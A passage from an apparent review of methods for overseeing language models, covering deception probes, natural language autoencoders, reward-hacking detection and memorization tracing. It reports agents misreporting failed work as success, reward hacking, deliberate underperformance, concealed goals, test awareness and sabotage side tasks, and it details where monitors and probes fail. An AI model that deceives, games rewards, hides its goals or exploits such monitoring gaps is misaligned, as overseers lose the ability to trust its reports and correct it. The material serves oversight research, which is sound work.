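The descriptions still contain real information. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blog author's age, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. It was nearly always more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself, so the activations evidently held information that the model couldn't report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, read only the text and did far better than Qwen3-8B did with either source. An overseer with access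 to a stronger model may therefore not need the NLA for such questions.

NLAs can also describe what fine-tuning changed. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models fine-tuned to keep a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and gave the difference to the NLA, which recovered the secret word for most of the models.

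### Changing behaviour by editing a description

Even a true claim about an activation may concern something that has no effect on the answer, as with a probe. jaisood, in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, found that NLAs could mention an influence on the model without reporting whether it changed the outcome. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for an effect by editing descriptions. They passed the original and the edited description through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ between the two results, and added it to the real activation:

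new **a** = **a** + α‖**a**‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α again sets the strength of the push. Using the difference helps because errors common to both reconstructions cancel out.

In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had begun the second, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then steered the model at that one token, using the difference between the activations reconstructed from the original and edited descriptions. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Steering worked only about half the time, and some of the results were odd.

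The edited text contained the word "mouse", so steering may simply have made that word more likely anywhere. A second experiment avoided this problem. A user asked for a random odd number, but the instructions to the model included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description of the formula. Steering with the difference between the two versions made the model give odd numbers more often than steering with a random direction did, even though the edit didn't mention any particular answer. This is better evidence that the model used what the NLA had described. However, the original behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

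An overseer could test the acetaminophen answer in the same way. If the NLA described the model as recalling an official limit of 4,000 mg, the overseer could change the number in the description to 3,000, steer the model with the difference and see whether the answer changed. Even if the answer stayed the same, the description could be right, because the number might matter at another layer or be spread across several tokens.

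## Detecting deception

A model that answers "4,000 mg" might be right, mistaken or lying, and its words would be the same in all three cases. Deception here means asserting something the model represents as false. To test a lie detector, researchers therefore need evidence of what the model believes as well as what is true.

This definition is narrower than the everyday one because it leaves out misleading omissions and true statements chosen to mislead. It also doesn't depend on the model's intentions. Under this definition, a lie can happen to be true, an odd consequence that Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues accept in *Telling FIBS* (2026). If a model represented the limit as 3,000 mg but told a user it was 4,000 mg, it would be lying even though the FDA's page gives 4,000 mg.

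### Evidence of what a model believes

Hollinsworth and colleagues at the research organization FAR.AI accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something. The first is information in the conversation, as when a tool reports that a payment failed and the model then tells the user it went through. The second is that the model gives one answer to a neutral question and a different one under pressure. The third is that developers trained the model on text it could predict well only by absorbing the belief.

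All of this evidence can mislead. A prompt that asks for role-play may temporarily change what the model believes instead of making it lie. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar et al., 2026) collected apparent lies from open models in 12 settings, mostly by comparing neutral answers with answers under pressure. When GPT-5 checked the labels with full information about each case, about 25% of the labels changed. Many cases in which a model seemed to abandon its belief to please the user were probably random variation in its answers.

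Training a model to say something doesn't guarantee that it believes it. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out that a model trained to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may have come to believe the claim, or it may produce the sentence as a reflex. They surveyed seven families of model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. A detector may therefore fail to find a lie in such a model because the model isn't lying.

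Tests of lie detection are also circular, because researchers can include a lie only if they can already prove that the model believes the opposite of what it says. The lies they test are therefore ones that at least one method can expose in at least one setting, and these may be easier to detect than the lies an overseer most needs to catch.

### What training data can show about a lie

Influence scores and text searches are of little use for catching a particular lie, because the same training can lead to both honest and dishonest answers. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained language models to play a game in which the prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and then either an ally or a rival asks for it. In the original version, a model earned 1 point for telling an ally the truth and lost 1 for lying. With a rival, it earned 1.5 points for lying and lost 2 for telling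 the truth.

Anyone who saw these rewards would know why the model lies to rivals. But to tell whether a particular answer of "1" is a lie, they would also need to know the secret value, which is in the prompt and not in the training data.

A list of influential training examples for the acetaminophen answer also wouldn't show whether the model represented 4,000 mg as false when it gave the answer. The list might include conversations that rewarded the model for telling users what they wanted to hear, which would be a reason for suspicion, and auditors can sometimes trace a concealed aim to its source this way. Activations are more relevant because they record the model's state when it answered.

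### A probe trained on instructed lies

The best-known deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), Goldowsky-Dill's team gave a model one of two instructions: "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", or the same sentence with "deceptive" in place of "honest". They then inserted the same factual statement as the model's response to both.

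The probe learned to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. To make the probe detect an intention to deceive rather than a false sentence, the researchers left out the last five tokens of each statement. For example, the probe might be trained on "The blue whale is the" but not on the word that made the sentence true or false.

They trained their probes on simple facts, using Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, and tested them on quite different behaviour, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety tests. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), logistic regression, the standard way to train a linear probe, separated deceptive responses from unrelated text better than difference-of-means and sparse-feature probes did. Its AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, which is impressive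 for a probe with such simple training data.

The researchers also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found that the published code set the threshold incorrectly. It pooled the scores of individual tokens, which gave long responses more weight, instead of averaging the scores within each response first. With the correct threshold, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses. The error doesn't affect the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds, but an overseer who uses the probe to flag responses has to choose one.

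Natarajan and colleagues also note that the probe sometimes flags completely honest responses, and that later work found it often flags fiction and role-play. The probe may partly detect whether the model is recalling facts or making things up.

### Larger probes for AI agents

An AI agent can take hundreds of actions between reports to its user, so a lie about its work can be hard to spot. Hollinsworth and colleagues built FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), a much larger training set for detecting such lies. It contains 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds, in which the conversation itself almost always shows whether the last response is false. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

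Many of the conversations end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The earlier answer may be true or false, and the reply may be honest or dishonest, which gives four combinations. A probe therefore can't succeed just by detecting an earlier lie or the word "Yes", because a dishonest "No" can follow a true answer.

The researchers compared ordinary linear probes with larger ones that combine activations from many tokens and layers. They tested both kinds on SHADE-Arena and BashArena, in which an agent works on an ordinary task and, in some runs, also has instructions to carry out a hidden one. After each action, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's score when the inserted reply was "Yes" with its score when the reply was "No".

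The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena. The strongest monitors that read only the agent's actions were large language models, and they reached 0.977 and 0.976. The gap was much larger at a fixed false-positive rate of 1%. On the largest Qwen model tested, one of the probes flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a monitor using Kimi K3, a leading open model. The probes also used far less computing, and on SHADE-Arena they kept improving with more training data, up to the full dataset.

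These agents were following instructions to misbehave, which may leave clearer traces than a plan of their own. The monitors couldn't read the agents' reasoning, which often reveals such plans. On BashArena, the researchers had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task", because more general questions caused false positives in long runs. An overseer who doesn't know what kind of misbehaviour to expect may not know which question to ask. In November 2026, FAR.AI published *SynthDeception*, a synthetic dataset of more realistic agent scenarios from several fields. It tested the FIBS probes on this dataset and trained new ones.

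*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, examines a related fault, reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut that earns a reward without doing the task properly. It reports reward hacking in 50 to 96% of runs across three leading open models and three common benchmarks. The researchers took the difference between average activations on simple synthetic code examples and found a direction that accompanies the behaviour. Internet texts about cheating and about machines built to do well on speed tests activated this direction strongly.

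Goodfire reports that probes for this signal caught reward hacking that language models missed when reading the agent's reasoning, and that the probes also worked well on data outside their training set. But reward hacking isn't necessarily deceptive. A model that copies a known solution and tells the user so has cheated without lying, so a probe for cheating can flag an honest report.

### Reading another model's transcript

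*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied lies that agents told without being instructed to. It tested nine models on 477 everyday tasks, such as returning purchases and managing email, with added pressure such as an order from an apparent authority or a corrupted file. In one run, an agent had to forward a return label but couldn't read the attachment. It created a text file with the same name as the attachment, emailed it and told the user that it had sent the printable label. It scored higher for task completion than an agent that admitted the problem.

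A language model checked each report for deception by comparing it with the record of what the agent had seen and done. Among the runs where it reached a verdict, the share with a deceptive report ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5 to 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the deceptive reports made explicit false claims ("falsification"), and most of the rest left out something important.

The researchers then trained linear probes to detect these reports. The test runs came from Gemini, whose activations they could not access, so they fed the transcripts to GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and probed its activations. The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 runs with false claims and 295 without. A combined detector, which also looked for omissions and evasive wording, reached 0.943.

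This method is useful to an overseer who has only a transcript, but the probe can't show what Gemini represented when it wrote its report. The probe detects something in GLM's activations as GLM reads about a failed action followed by a claim of success, much as a human reader might notice the contradiction. Without that contradiction in the transcript, GLM would have no access to Gemini's private belief.

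### False alarms when lies are rare

Despite its AUROC of 0.979, the falsification probe caught only 18.9% of the false reports at its strictest threshold, which allows false alarms on 1% of neutral turns. It caught 56.8% when 2% false alarms were allowed, and all of them at 5%. The detection rate is per trajectory (a complete run of the agent), while the false-alarm rate is per turn. Trajectories in this benchmark average 16 turns, so a run without any deception has about 16 chances to cause a false alarm.

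Precision also depends on how common such lies are. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Selena Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2%. Coding sessions differ from the benchmark's tasks, so this rate is only illustrative. At 2%, 200 out of 10,000 sessions would be deceptive and 9,800 honest.

At the 2% threshold, the probe would catch about 114 of the 200 deceptive sessions. If false alarms occur independently from turn to turn, an honest session of 16 turns has a 27.6% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁶) of at least one. The probe would then flag about 2,707 honest sessions, and only 4% of all flagged sessions would be deceptive.

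| False alarms per neutral turn | Deceptive sessions caught (of 200) | Honest sessions flagged (of 9,800) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38 | 1,456 | 2.5% |
| 2% | 114 | 2,707 | 4.0% |
| 5% | 200 | 5,487 | 3.5% |

A stricter threshold doesn't help here because it reduces detections faster than false alarms. Treating false alarms as independent is a rough assumption, since they may cluster in certain sessions, such as those that involve writing fiction. If the 3,136 false alarms at the 2% threshold were concentrated in as few sessions as possible, they would affect only 196 sessions, and precision would be 37%.

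If half of all sessions were deceptive, about the lowest rate of reward hacking that Goodfire found, the same probe at the 2% threshold would be right about two thirds of the time. When lies are rare, the probe would work better as a first filter for a more careful reviewer. In the example, the reviewer would read about 2,800 sessions instead of 10,000, but would not see 86 of the 200 deceptive ones.

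### Models trained to hide what they believe

To get better evidence of belief, Cooney and colleagues built 13 model organisms of seven types for their own tests. Each was trained to reason openly about a hidden fact or habit before answering, but to deny it in the answer. One type believes that the user is a woman, another fabricates citations on AI safety, and another deliberately does badly at mathematics when the question is in English. The researchers kept only the lies where the model's written reasoning clearly showed the belief.

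They had trained the models on this reasoning, so it might not have reflected a real belief. They also tested some of the models on new tasks that depended on the belief without mentioning it. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, the model trained to believe the user was a woman used the feminine form *allée*. On such tasks, the models trained to hold a belief about the user's gender acted on it 60% of the time for one base model and 78% for the other.

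The study compared four detectors. The first was a language model that read the reasoning and the answer, and the second was a probe like Apollo's. The third, the Did-You-Lie probe, read the model's activations as it answered "did you lie in the last message?" The fourth used the model's probabilities for answering "yes" and "no" to 50 unrelated questions to judge whether it had just lied.

Cooney and colleagues first tested the detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion weights, using prompts that instructed or pressured the models to lie. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. Three did much worse on the trained organisms, the exception being the one that read the reasoning. The table gives median results for these three, with prompted lies from the same base models for comparison. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the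 share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo-style probe still tended to score lies above honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.75. But at the threshold the researchers had set using ordinary conversations, it did hardly better than guessing. An overseer examining an unfamiliar model would have the same problem, because they would have no labelled lies from that model to set a better threshold.

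The detector that read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the organisms, but the test favoured it because the researchers had selected lies in which the model's reasoning revealed its belief. They conclude that lie detectors may be useful as one of several auditing tools, but that no current detector can support a confident claim such as "this model does not believe it has a hidden goal".

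Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their larger probes on seven of these organisms and one of their own. The probes had to distinguish lies, in which a model denied a goal it had, from honest denials. The AUROC was 0.90 or higher on five of the eight organisms, reaching 0.997 on one. It was 0.81 and 0.83 on the two organisms with beliefs about gender, and 0.63 on the one that did badly at mathematics.

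This is much better than the earlier probes, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because the researchers removed doubtful cases. They kept only lies that a monitor could recognize from the reasoning and honest denials that it did not flag. A simpler method, which asks the model whether it answered truthfully and compares the probabilities of the two possible replies, did as well. Its median AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe, so the probe added little to the model's own answer on these organisms.

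Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the mathematics organism may not represent its goal when asked about it. When they put an example of the hidden behaviour in the conversation, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. Their explanation is plausible, but one could excuse almost any failure the same way, so it needs separate evidence about the belief. They looked for some with another tool that describes activations in words.

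The researchers' own model organism shows how a belief can depend on context. They trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. For users of the free service, it behaves like the original model. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the probe flagged 94% of its denials to business customers but only 2% of the same kind of denial to free users. The weights and training data were identical for both, so a list of training examples could have revealed the hidden goal without showing when the model was lying about it. An auditor who probed the model only as a free user would probably have missed the goal.

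The same probes also did well on false statements that researchers had not deliberately induced. Chinese-developed models often repeat the Chinese government's position on politically sensitive questions. On 90 such questions, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.98 for every model except the smallest, with a language model judging which answers were false. The models sometimes answered these questions truthfully, which supports the inference that they did not believe their false answers.

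### Different kinds of deception

A single probe may not work for every kind of lie. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the differences in performance, and no other factor explained more than 3%.

They then wrote instructions for specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. A probe built from the original Apollo instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on separate examples, reached 0.721. Choosing the best specialized probe for each dataset gave 0.797.

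The largest gain was on questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict facts they can otherwise state correctly. The original instructions gave an AUROC of 0.374, worse than guessing, and instructions about lying under pressure raised it to 0.697. However, the researchers picked the specialized probes after seeing how they scored on each dataset, so 0.797 is an upper limit. Their experiments on synthetic data suggest that an overseer who knows the kind of deception in advance could come close to that score. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the information was in the activations, but it was difficult to find without labelled examples of the right kind.

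Hopkins and colleagues found the same problem with a different method. They fine-tuned whole models to say whether they had lied, training on half of the types of lie and testing on the other half. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the trained types but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on new ones. More varied training data didn't help. Transfer to new types depended on their surface similarity to the trained ones. Training on one kind of claimed inability helped models detect another, such as pretending to be bad at chess, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

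A possible reason comes from one of their settings, in which the researchers used examples to teach models that the starred answer is correct. The models then chose wrong answers that were starred and explained their choices without mentioning the star. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model may have no access to the real cause of its choice. In that case the explanation is false, but the model doesn't represent it as false, so a detector trained to label it a lie learns to detect something other than lying.

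These detectors were not activation probes, and the FIBS probes were trained on far more varied data than Apollo's. The FIBS results suggest that larger, more varied training data can improve transfer, although Hopkins and colleagues found no such benefit. Both results are a reason to test a detector on kinds of lies missing from its training data.

*The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports that sparse features automatically labelled as deception failed to prevent clear cases of strategic lying. It attributes this either to the labels missing the relevant features or to strategic deception being spread across too many features. In a separate test on insider trading, the features did show some clear differences between models' responses.

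### Why a truth probe can score backwards

An AUROC below 0.5, like the one on MASK, seems to suggest that a lying model hides the truth or no longer represents it. Jayabahu shows that the probe's training data can produce the same result. The game with allies and rivals has four possible cases:

| Who asks | Secret value | Answer that earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
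| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, because the model is honest there. In those conversations, the secret value and the rewarded answer are always the same, so nothing in the data determines which one the probe will follow. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

In conversations with a rival, the rewarded answer is the opposite of the secret value. A probe that follows the secret value still gives high scores when the value is 1, but a probe that follows the rewarded answer gives high scores when the value is 0, so it ranks every case backwards. Both probes would have passed a test on new conversations with allies, where the two match.

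If a probe trained on allies has an AUROC of *a* for the secret value on rival conversations, it has an AUROC of 1 − *a* for the rewarded answer. A probe that scores near zero for the secret value therefore separates the two values almost perfectly, but in the wrong order. If it had no information about the secret value, it would score about 0.5.

Jayabahu tested this on a Gemma model with nine billion weights that lied to rivals every time. The model replied with letters whose meanings changed between conversations, so a probe couldn't succeed by learning a fixed value for each letter. The probe trained on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on rivals, averaged over three separately trained models.

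This can be fixed by training the probe on conversations with both allies and rivals, each labelled with the secret value. In some of these examples the secret value differs from the rewarded answer, so only a probe that tracks the secret value can fit them all. On the same rival conversations, this probe scored 1.000 for all three models, so the models still represented the secret value while they lied.

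The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the two labels, because the repaired probe also had about twice as many training examples. The prompt states the secret value, so the probe may have read a copy of it rather than a belief the model had formed. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model uses the information. Jayabahu does not claim that aliasing caused the low score on MASK or other failures researchers have reported.

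Aliasing also doesn't always make a probe score backwards. Jayabahu trained two copies of a Llama model with different training settings. The probe trained on allies scored 0.056 on the copy that had learned to lie to rivals and 0.815 on the copy that gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret value was. A developer can't tell from the probe's training data alone which result to expect.

Retraining a probe can cause a similar mistake. Jayabahu gave one model 14 system prompts and trained a new probe for each. With one prompt, the new probe scored 0.080 on rivals, while a probe trained earlier with a reference prompt scored 0.986 on the same conversations. Both were perfectly accurate on allies. An overseer who retrains a probe after every update could therefore conclude that a model has started to hide the truth when only the probe has changed.

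A probe trained only on honest answers to the acetaminophen question might learn to detect which dose the model is about to give. If the model then lied by saying 3,000 mg, the probe would indicate that it believed 3,000. Avoiding this requires training examples in which the model knows one dose and states another. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) similarly proposes training examples in which instructions conflict with the correct answers to simple questions. Both remedies require labelled lies, and labelling them requires evidence of what the model believes.

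### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A model that can tell a test from real use could behave well only during tests. Cooney and colleagues point out that it could also make its lies easier to detect in a test than in real use, so a detector's test results would overstate how well it works. Sometimes models write in their reasoning that they seem to be in a test, and an overseer can read it. Overseers have a harder time when a model represents its situation as a test without mentioning this.

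Unlike probes, natural language autoencoders (NLAs) let an overseer look for deception without choosing a concept in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues obtained NLA descriptions in which Claude suspected it was being tested, although it had not said so in its written output.

Researchers can check an NLA's claims about the prompt against the prompt, but they have no text for checking its claims about a suspicion the model didn't express. The model's denial doesn't settle the matter, since the overseer is looking for awareness that the model may be concealing. A good reconstruction of the activation doesn't settle it either, because false descriptions can also produce one.

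The NLA might also describe a suspicion that the model doesn't have. Many safety tests contain unlikely coincidences, such as an email that gives the model an easy opportunity for blackmail. If the activation represents only a contrived story, the NLA may add that the model suspects a test, because that is a natural thing to write about such a story.

An overseer can still check indirectly, by seeing whether the theme recurs across neighbouring tokens and whether it is more common in tests than in ordinary conversations on similar subjects. The overseer can also steer the model with an edited description in which the model believes the situation is real. If the model then misbehaves more often than it does after being steered in a random direction, it was probably using something like the suspicion in the NLA's description.

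## Detecting memorized text

Training data are useful for finding out whether a model is repeating text it was trained on, which matters to copyright holders and to anyone who judges a model by its test scores. They reveal little about whether an answer is a lie.

### What counts as memorized

Verbatim recitation means reproducing a training text word for word. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test. Researchers take 100 tokens of training text, give the model the first 50, and count the text as extracted if the model produces the other 50 exactly.

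Tests for near-copying allow small differences. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) use continuations of 48 tokens and accept up to 12 insertions, deletions or replacements. Such a test catches more copying than one that requires an exact match. According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a model can sometimes produce a near-verbatim copy of a copyrighted work that nobody can extract from it word for word.

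Both tests compare an output with a text, but neither shows that the model needed to see that text to produce the output. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes passages that models completed exactly even though researchers had filtered them out of the training data. These include a run of calendar dates, the letters of the alphabet and a numbered list of American presidents with their terms of office. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with a small OLMo model, and many of the passages the model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate.

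Counterfactual memorization deals with this problem by asking how well a model would do on a text if that text had not been in its training data. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a text *x* as

mem(*x*) = average *M* for models trained with *x* − average *M* for models trained without *x*

where *M* is the share of the text's tokens that a model predicts correctly, given the tokens before each one. The accuracies in this table are invented.

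| Text | Trained with it | Trained without it | Counterfactual memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| A local newspaper's report of a flood | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| The proverb "A stitch in time saves nine" | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

A model might recite both a flood report and a proverb, but only its performance on the flood report depends on that particular document having been in the training data. The proverb appears on thousands of pages, so removing one of them would barely affect how well the model recites it.

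To avoid retraining for every text, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. About 100 models were trained on any given document and about 300 were not, so the researchers could score every document by comparing the two groups. A news report entirely in capital letters scored 0.65. Notices about stock options, generated by a website from a template, scored about 0.04. Some very difficult texts also scored low, because even the models trained on them had not learned them.

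Among news articles with near-duplicates, the counterfactual score tended to fall as the number of duplicates rose (correlation −0.39), whereas a model becomes more likely to recite a text the more often it is repeated. A famous novel with many copies online may therefore score low even if the model can recite whole chapters. Computing the score also takes hundreds of training runs, which is infeasible for a large model, so overseers need a quicker method.

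### Searching trillions of tokens

OLMoTrace can search OLMo's 4.6 trillion training tokens in seconds because Liu and colleagues indexed them in advance with a suffix array. The suffix array lists every position in the training data, sorted by the text that begins there, as a dictionary sorts words.

If an answer contains the words "4,000 mg in 24 hours or", this text might fall between two index entries that begin "4,000 mg in 24 hours may cause" and "4,000 mg in a day". Entries that share a longer opening with the answer are closer to it in the sorted order, so one of these two neighbours must give the longest match. Here the first entry does, with "4,000 mg in 24 hours". Each step of the search halves the remaining part of the index, so about 42 steps are enough for 4.6 trillion entries. OLMoTrace runs this search from every token of the answer in parallel and then drops any match that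 lies inside a longer one.

Most of the remaining matches are ordinary phrases. To find the distinctive ones, OLMoTrace multiplies the training-data frequencies of all the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the smallest products. For example, a match of two tokens that each occur once in a million (a product of 10⁻¹²) ranks above a match of four tokens that each make up 1% of the data (10⁻⁸). The system keeps one match for every 20 tokens of the answer, or about 23 for an answer of average length.

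It then fetches up to ten passages for each match, picking them at random if there are more, and ranks them by BM25 with the question and answer together as the query. The machine needs 40 terabytes of fast disk but no graphics processor. GPT-4o's relevance ratings averaged 1.82 out of 3 for the top-ranked document and 1.50 for the top five, so many of the documents are only loosely related to the answer.

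### What a match proves

A match between a model's output and its training data proves that the model could have learned the words there, but not that any copy caused the output. The passages OLMoTrace displays may be a random ten out of thousands, and the model might have produced the words without any of them. In one example, OLMo solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, and OLMoTrace found one line of the solution word for word in the training data. The line calculates the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10. The match would look the same whether the model had recalled the line or worked it out.

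The absence of a match proves even less, because a paraphrase can carry the same content in different words. A page that tells adults not to exceed 4 g daily gives the same acetaminophen limit as "4,000 mg in 24 hours", but an exact search would not match the two. Exact search has a similar weakness with code, since a programmer can rename every variable without changing what a program does. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on fragments of 7 tokens, which seldom contained a changed name. On fragments longer than 15 tokens, its score for ranking the true source was 30 to 45 percentage points below that of a rival method, because each new name broke the match into short pieces that many other programs also contained.

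### Books inside models

Sometimes an output is so long and so close to a known text that people can tell it was memorized without checking the training data. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 downloadable models on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, even in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized some of them completely, including *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, which it could reproduce almost word for word.

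Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025, all of which newer models have since overtaken. They counted only long stretches of nearly identical text, so common phrases did not add to the totals. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the same novel and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% and GPT-4.1 reproduced 4.0%, but both did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. The settings differed between models, so these figures are not a ranking of how much each model has memorized. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, and most of their attempts recovered 10% or less.

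A model could not reproduce three quarters of a novel by chance or general writing skill, so the text must have been in its training data in some form. This reasoning works only for long passages that the overseer already has for comparison, so it can't show whether a single sentence about a drug dose came from the training data.

### Recall and reasoning in the activations

For short answers, researchers have looked for signs of recitation inside the model, which would be especially useful if the training data are secret. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared activations on questions that required reasoning, such as working out (5 + 2) × 3, with activations on questions that required a stored fact, such as the capital of the United States. The difference between the two average activations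 gave a direction that separated the two kinds of question in eight models from four families.

GPT-4o rated how much reasoning each question needed. An activation's position along the direction had a rank correlation of 0.84 with these ratings in a Llama model and 0.75 in a Mistral model. Some of this agreement is built in, because the researchers also used the ratings to sort many of the questions they calculated the direction from. Steering is better evidence that the models use the direction. Pushing activations towards reasoning on reasoning questions, and away from it on factual ones, improved performance on both.

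Hong and colleagues use "memorization" to mean a failure to generalize from familiar problems to altered ones. The direction they find in a model's activations shows whether a question calls for recall or reasoning. It can't show that a particular text was in the training data, because a model has to recall the capital of the United States whether it read the fact once or a million times.

*RADAR* (Kattamuri, Fartale and colleagues, 2025) has the same limitation, although it is meant to detect test questions that a model saw in training. It calculates 37 features of a model's internal activity, such as how early in its layers the model becomes confident and how narrowly it focuses on particular words. The researchers trained classifiers on 30 prompts to distinguish recall from reasoning, then tested them on 100 others. The classifiers were right on 93 of the 100, including all 70 of the clearer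 cases but only 23 of the 30 ambiguous ones. With so few ambiguous prompts, the true accuracy on such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 59 to 88%.

A more serious problem is that the researchers labelled prompts by their wording, without checking what the model had seen in training. They labelled "The capital of France is" as recall and "If X is the capital of France, then X is" as reasoning, so a classifier could do well by detecting the word "if". They also used only DialoGPT-medium, a small and fairly old chatbot model.

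None of these studies used sparse features. In the earlier tests, linear probes beat sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests, and those results give little reason to expect sparse features to do better than probes at a task with labelled examples.

### Recitation and the curvature of the loss

Merullo and colleagues at Goodfire looked for memorization in a model's weights. If a model has memorized a text exactly, changing its weights slightly in certain directions sharply increases its loss on that text, which means the loss has high curvature in those directions. But different memorized texts depend on different directions, so each of these directions has low curvature when averaged over many texts. For example, a direction with a curvature of 10 for one text in a thousand and 0 for the rest has an average curvature of 0.01, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for every text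 has an average of 1. Directions with low average curvature are therefore the most likely to matter for only a few texts.

The researchers estimated the average curvature with K-FAC, the approximation also used for influence functions. They then removed the flattest directions from parts of three layers of OLMo-2 7B. Exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 3.4% on a set of memorized training passages and from 99.9% to 16.1% on famous quotations. Another method, trained on known memorized passages, reduced recitation to 6.0% on similar passages but only to 60% on the quotations. The curvature method thus removed much more of the memorized text that nobody had identified in advance.

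The edit also affected other abilities. The table gives the share of its original performance that the model kept.

| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics, mainly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Answering from a text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The edit reduced the model's recall of rare facts the most. Accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78%, while accuracy on more common facts, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed. In one arithmetic problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same correct steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model had memorized such sums or calculates them with specialized directions that the edit happened to remove.

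This overlap makes the method hard to use for judging a single answer, and the researchers did not test it for that. If an overseer asked the original and the edited model the acetaminophen question and got different answers, the original might have been reciting, or the answer might have changed because the dose is a rarely mentioned fact, even if the model had never memorized a sentence about it. Curvature also may not reveal how often a model saw something. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that a related measure in image generators did not reflect how many copies of an individual image were in the training data.

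### Benchmark questions in training data

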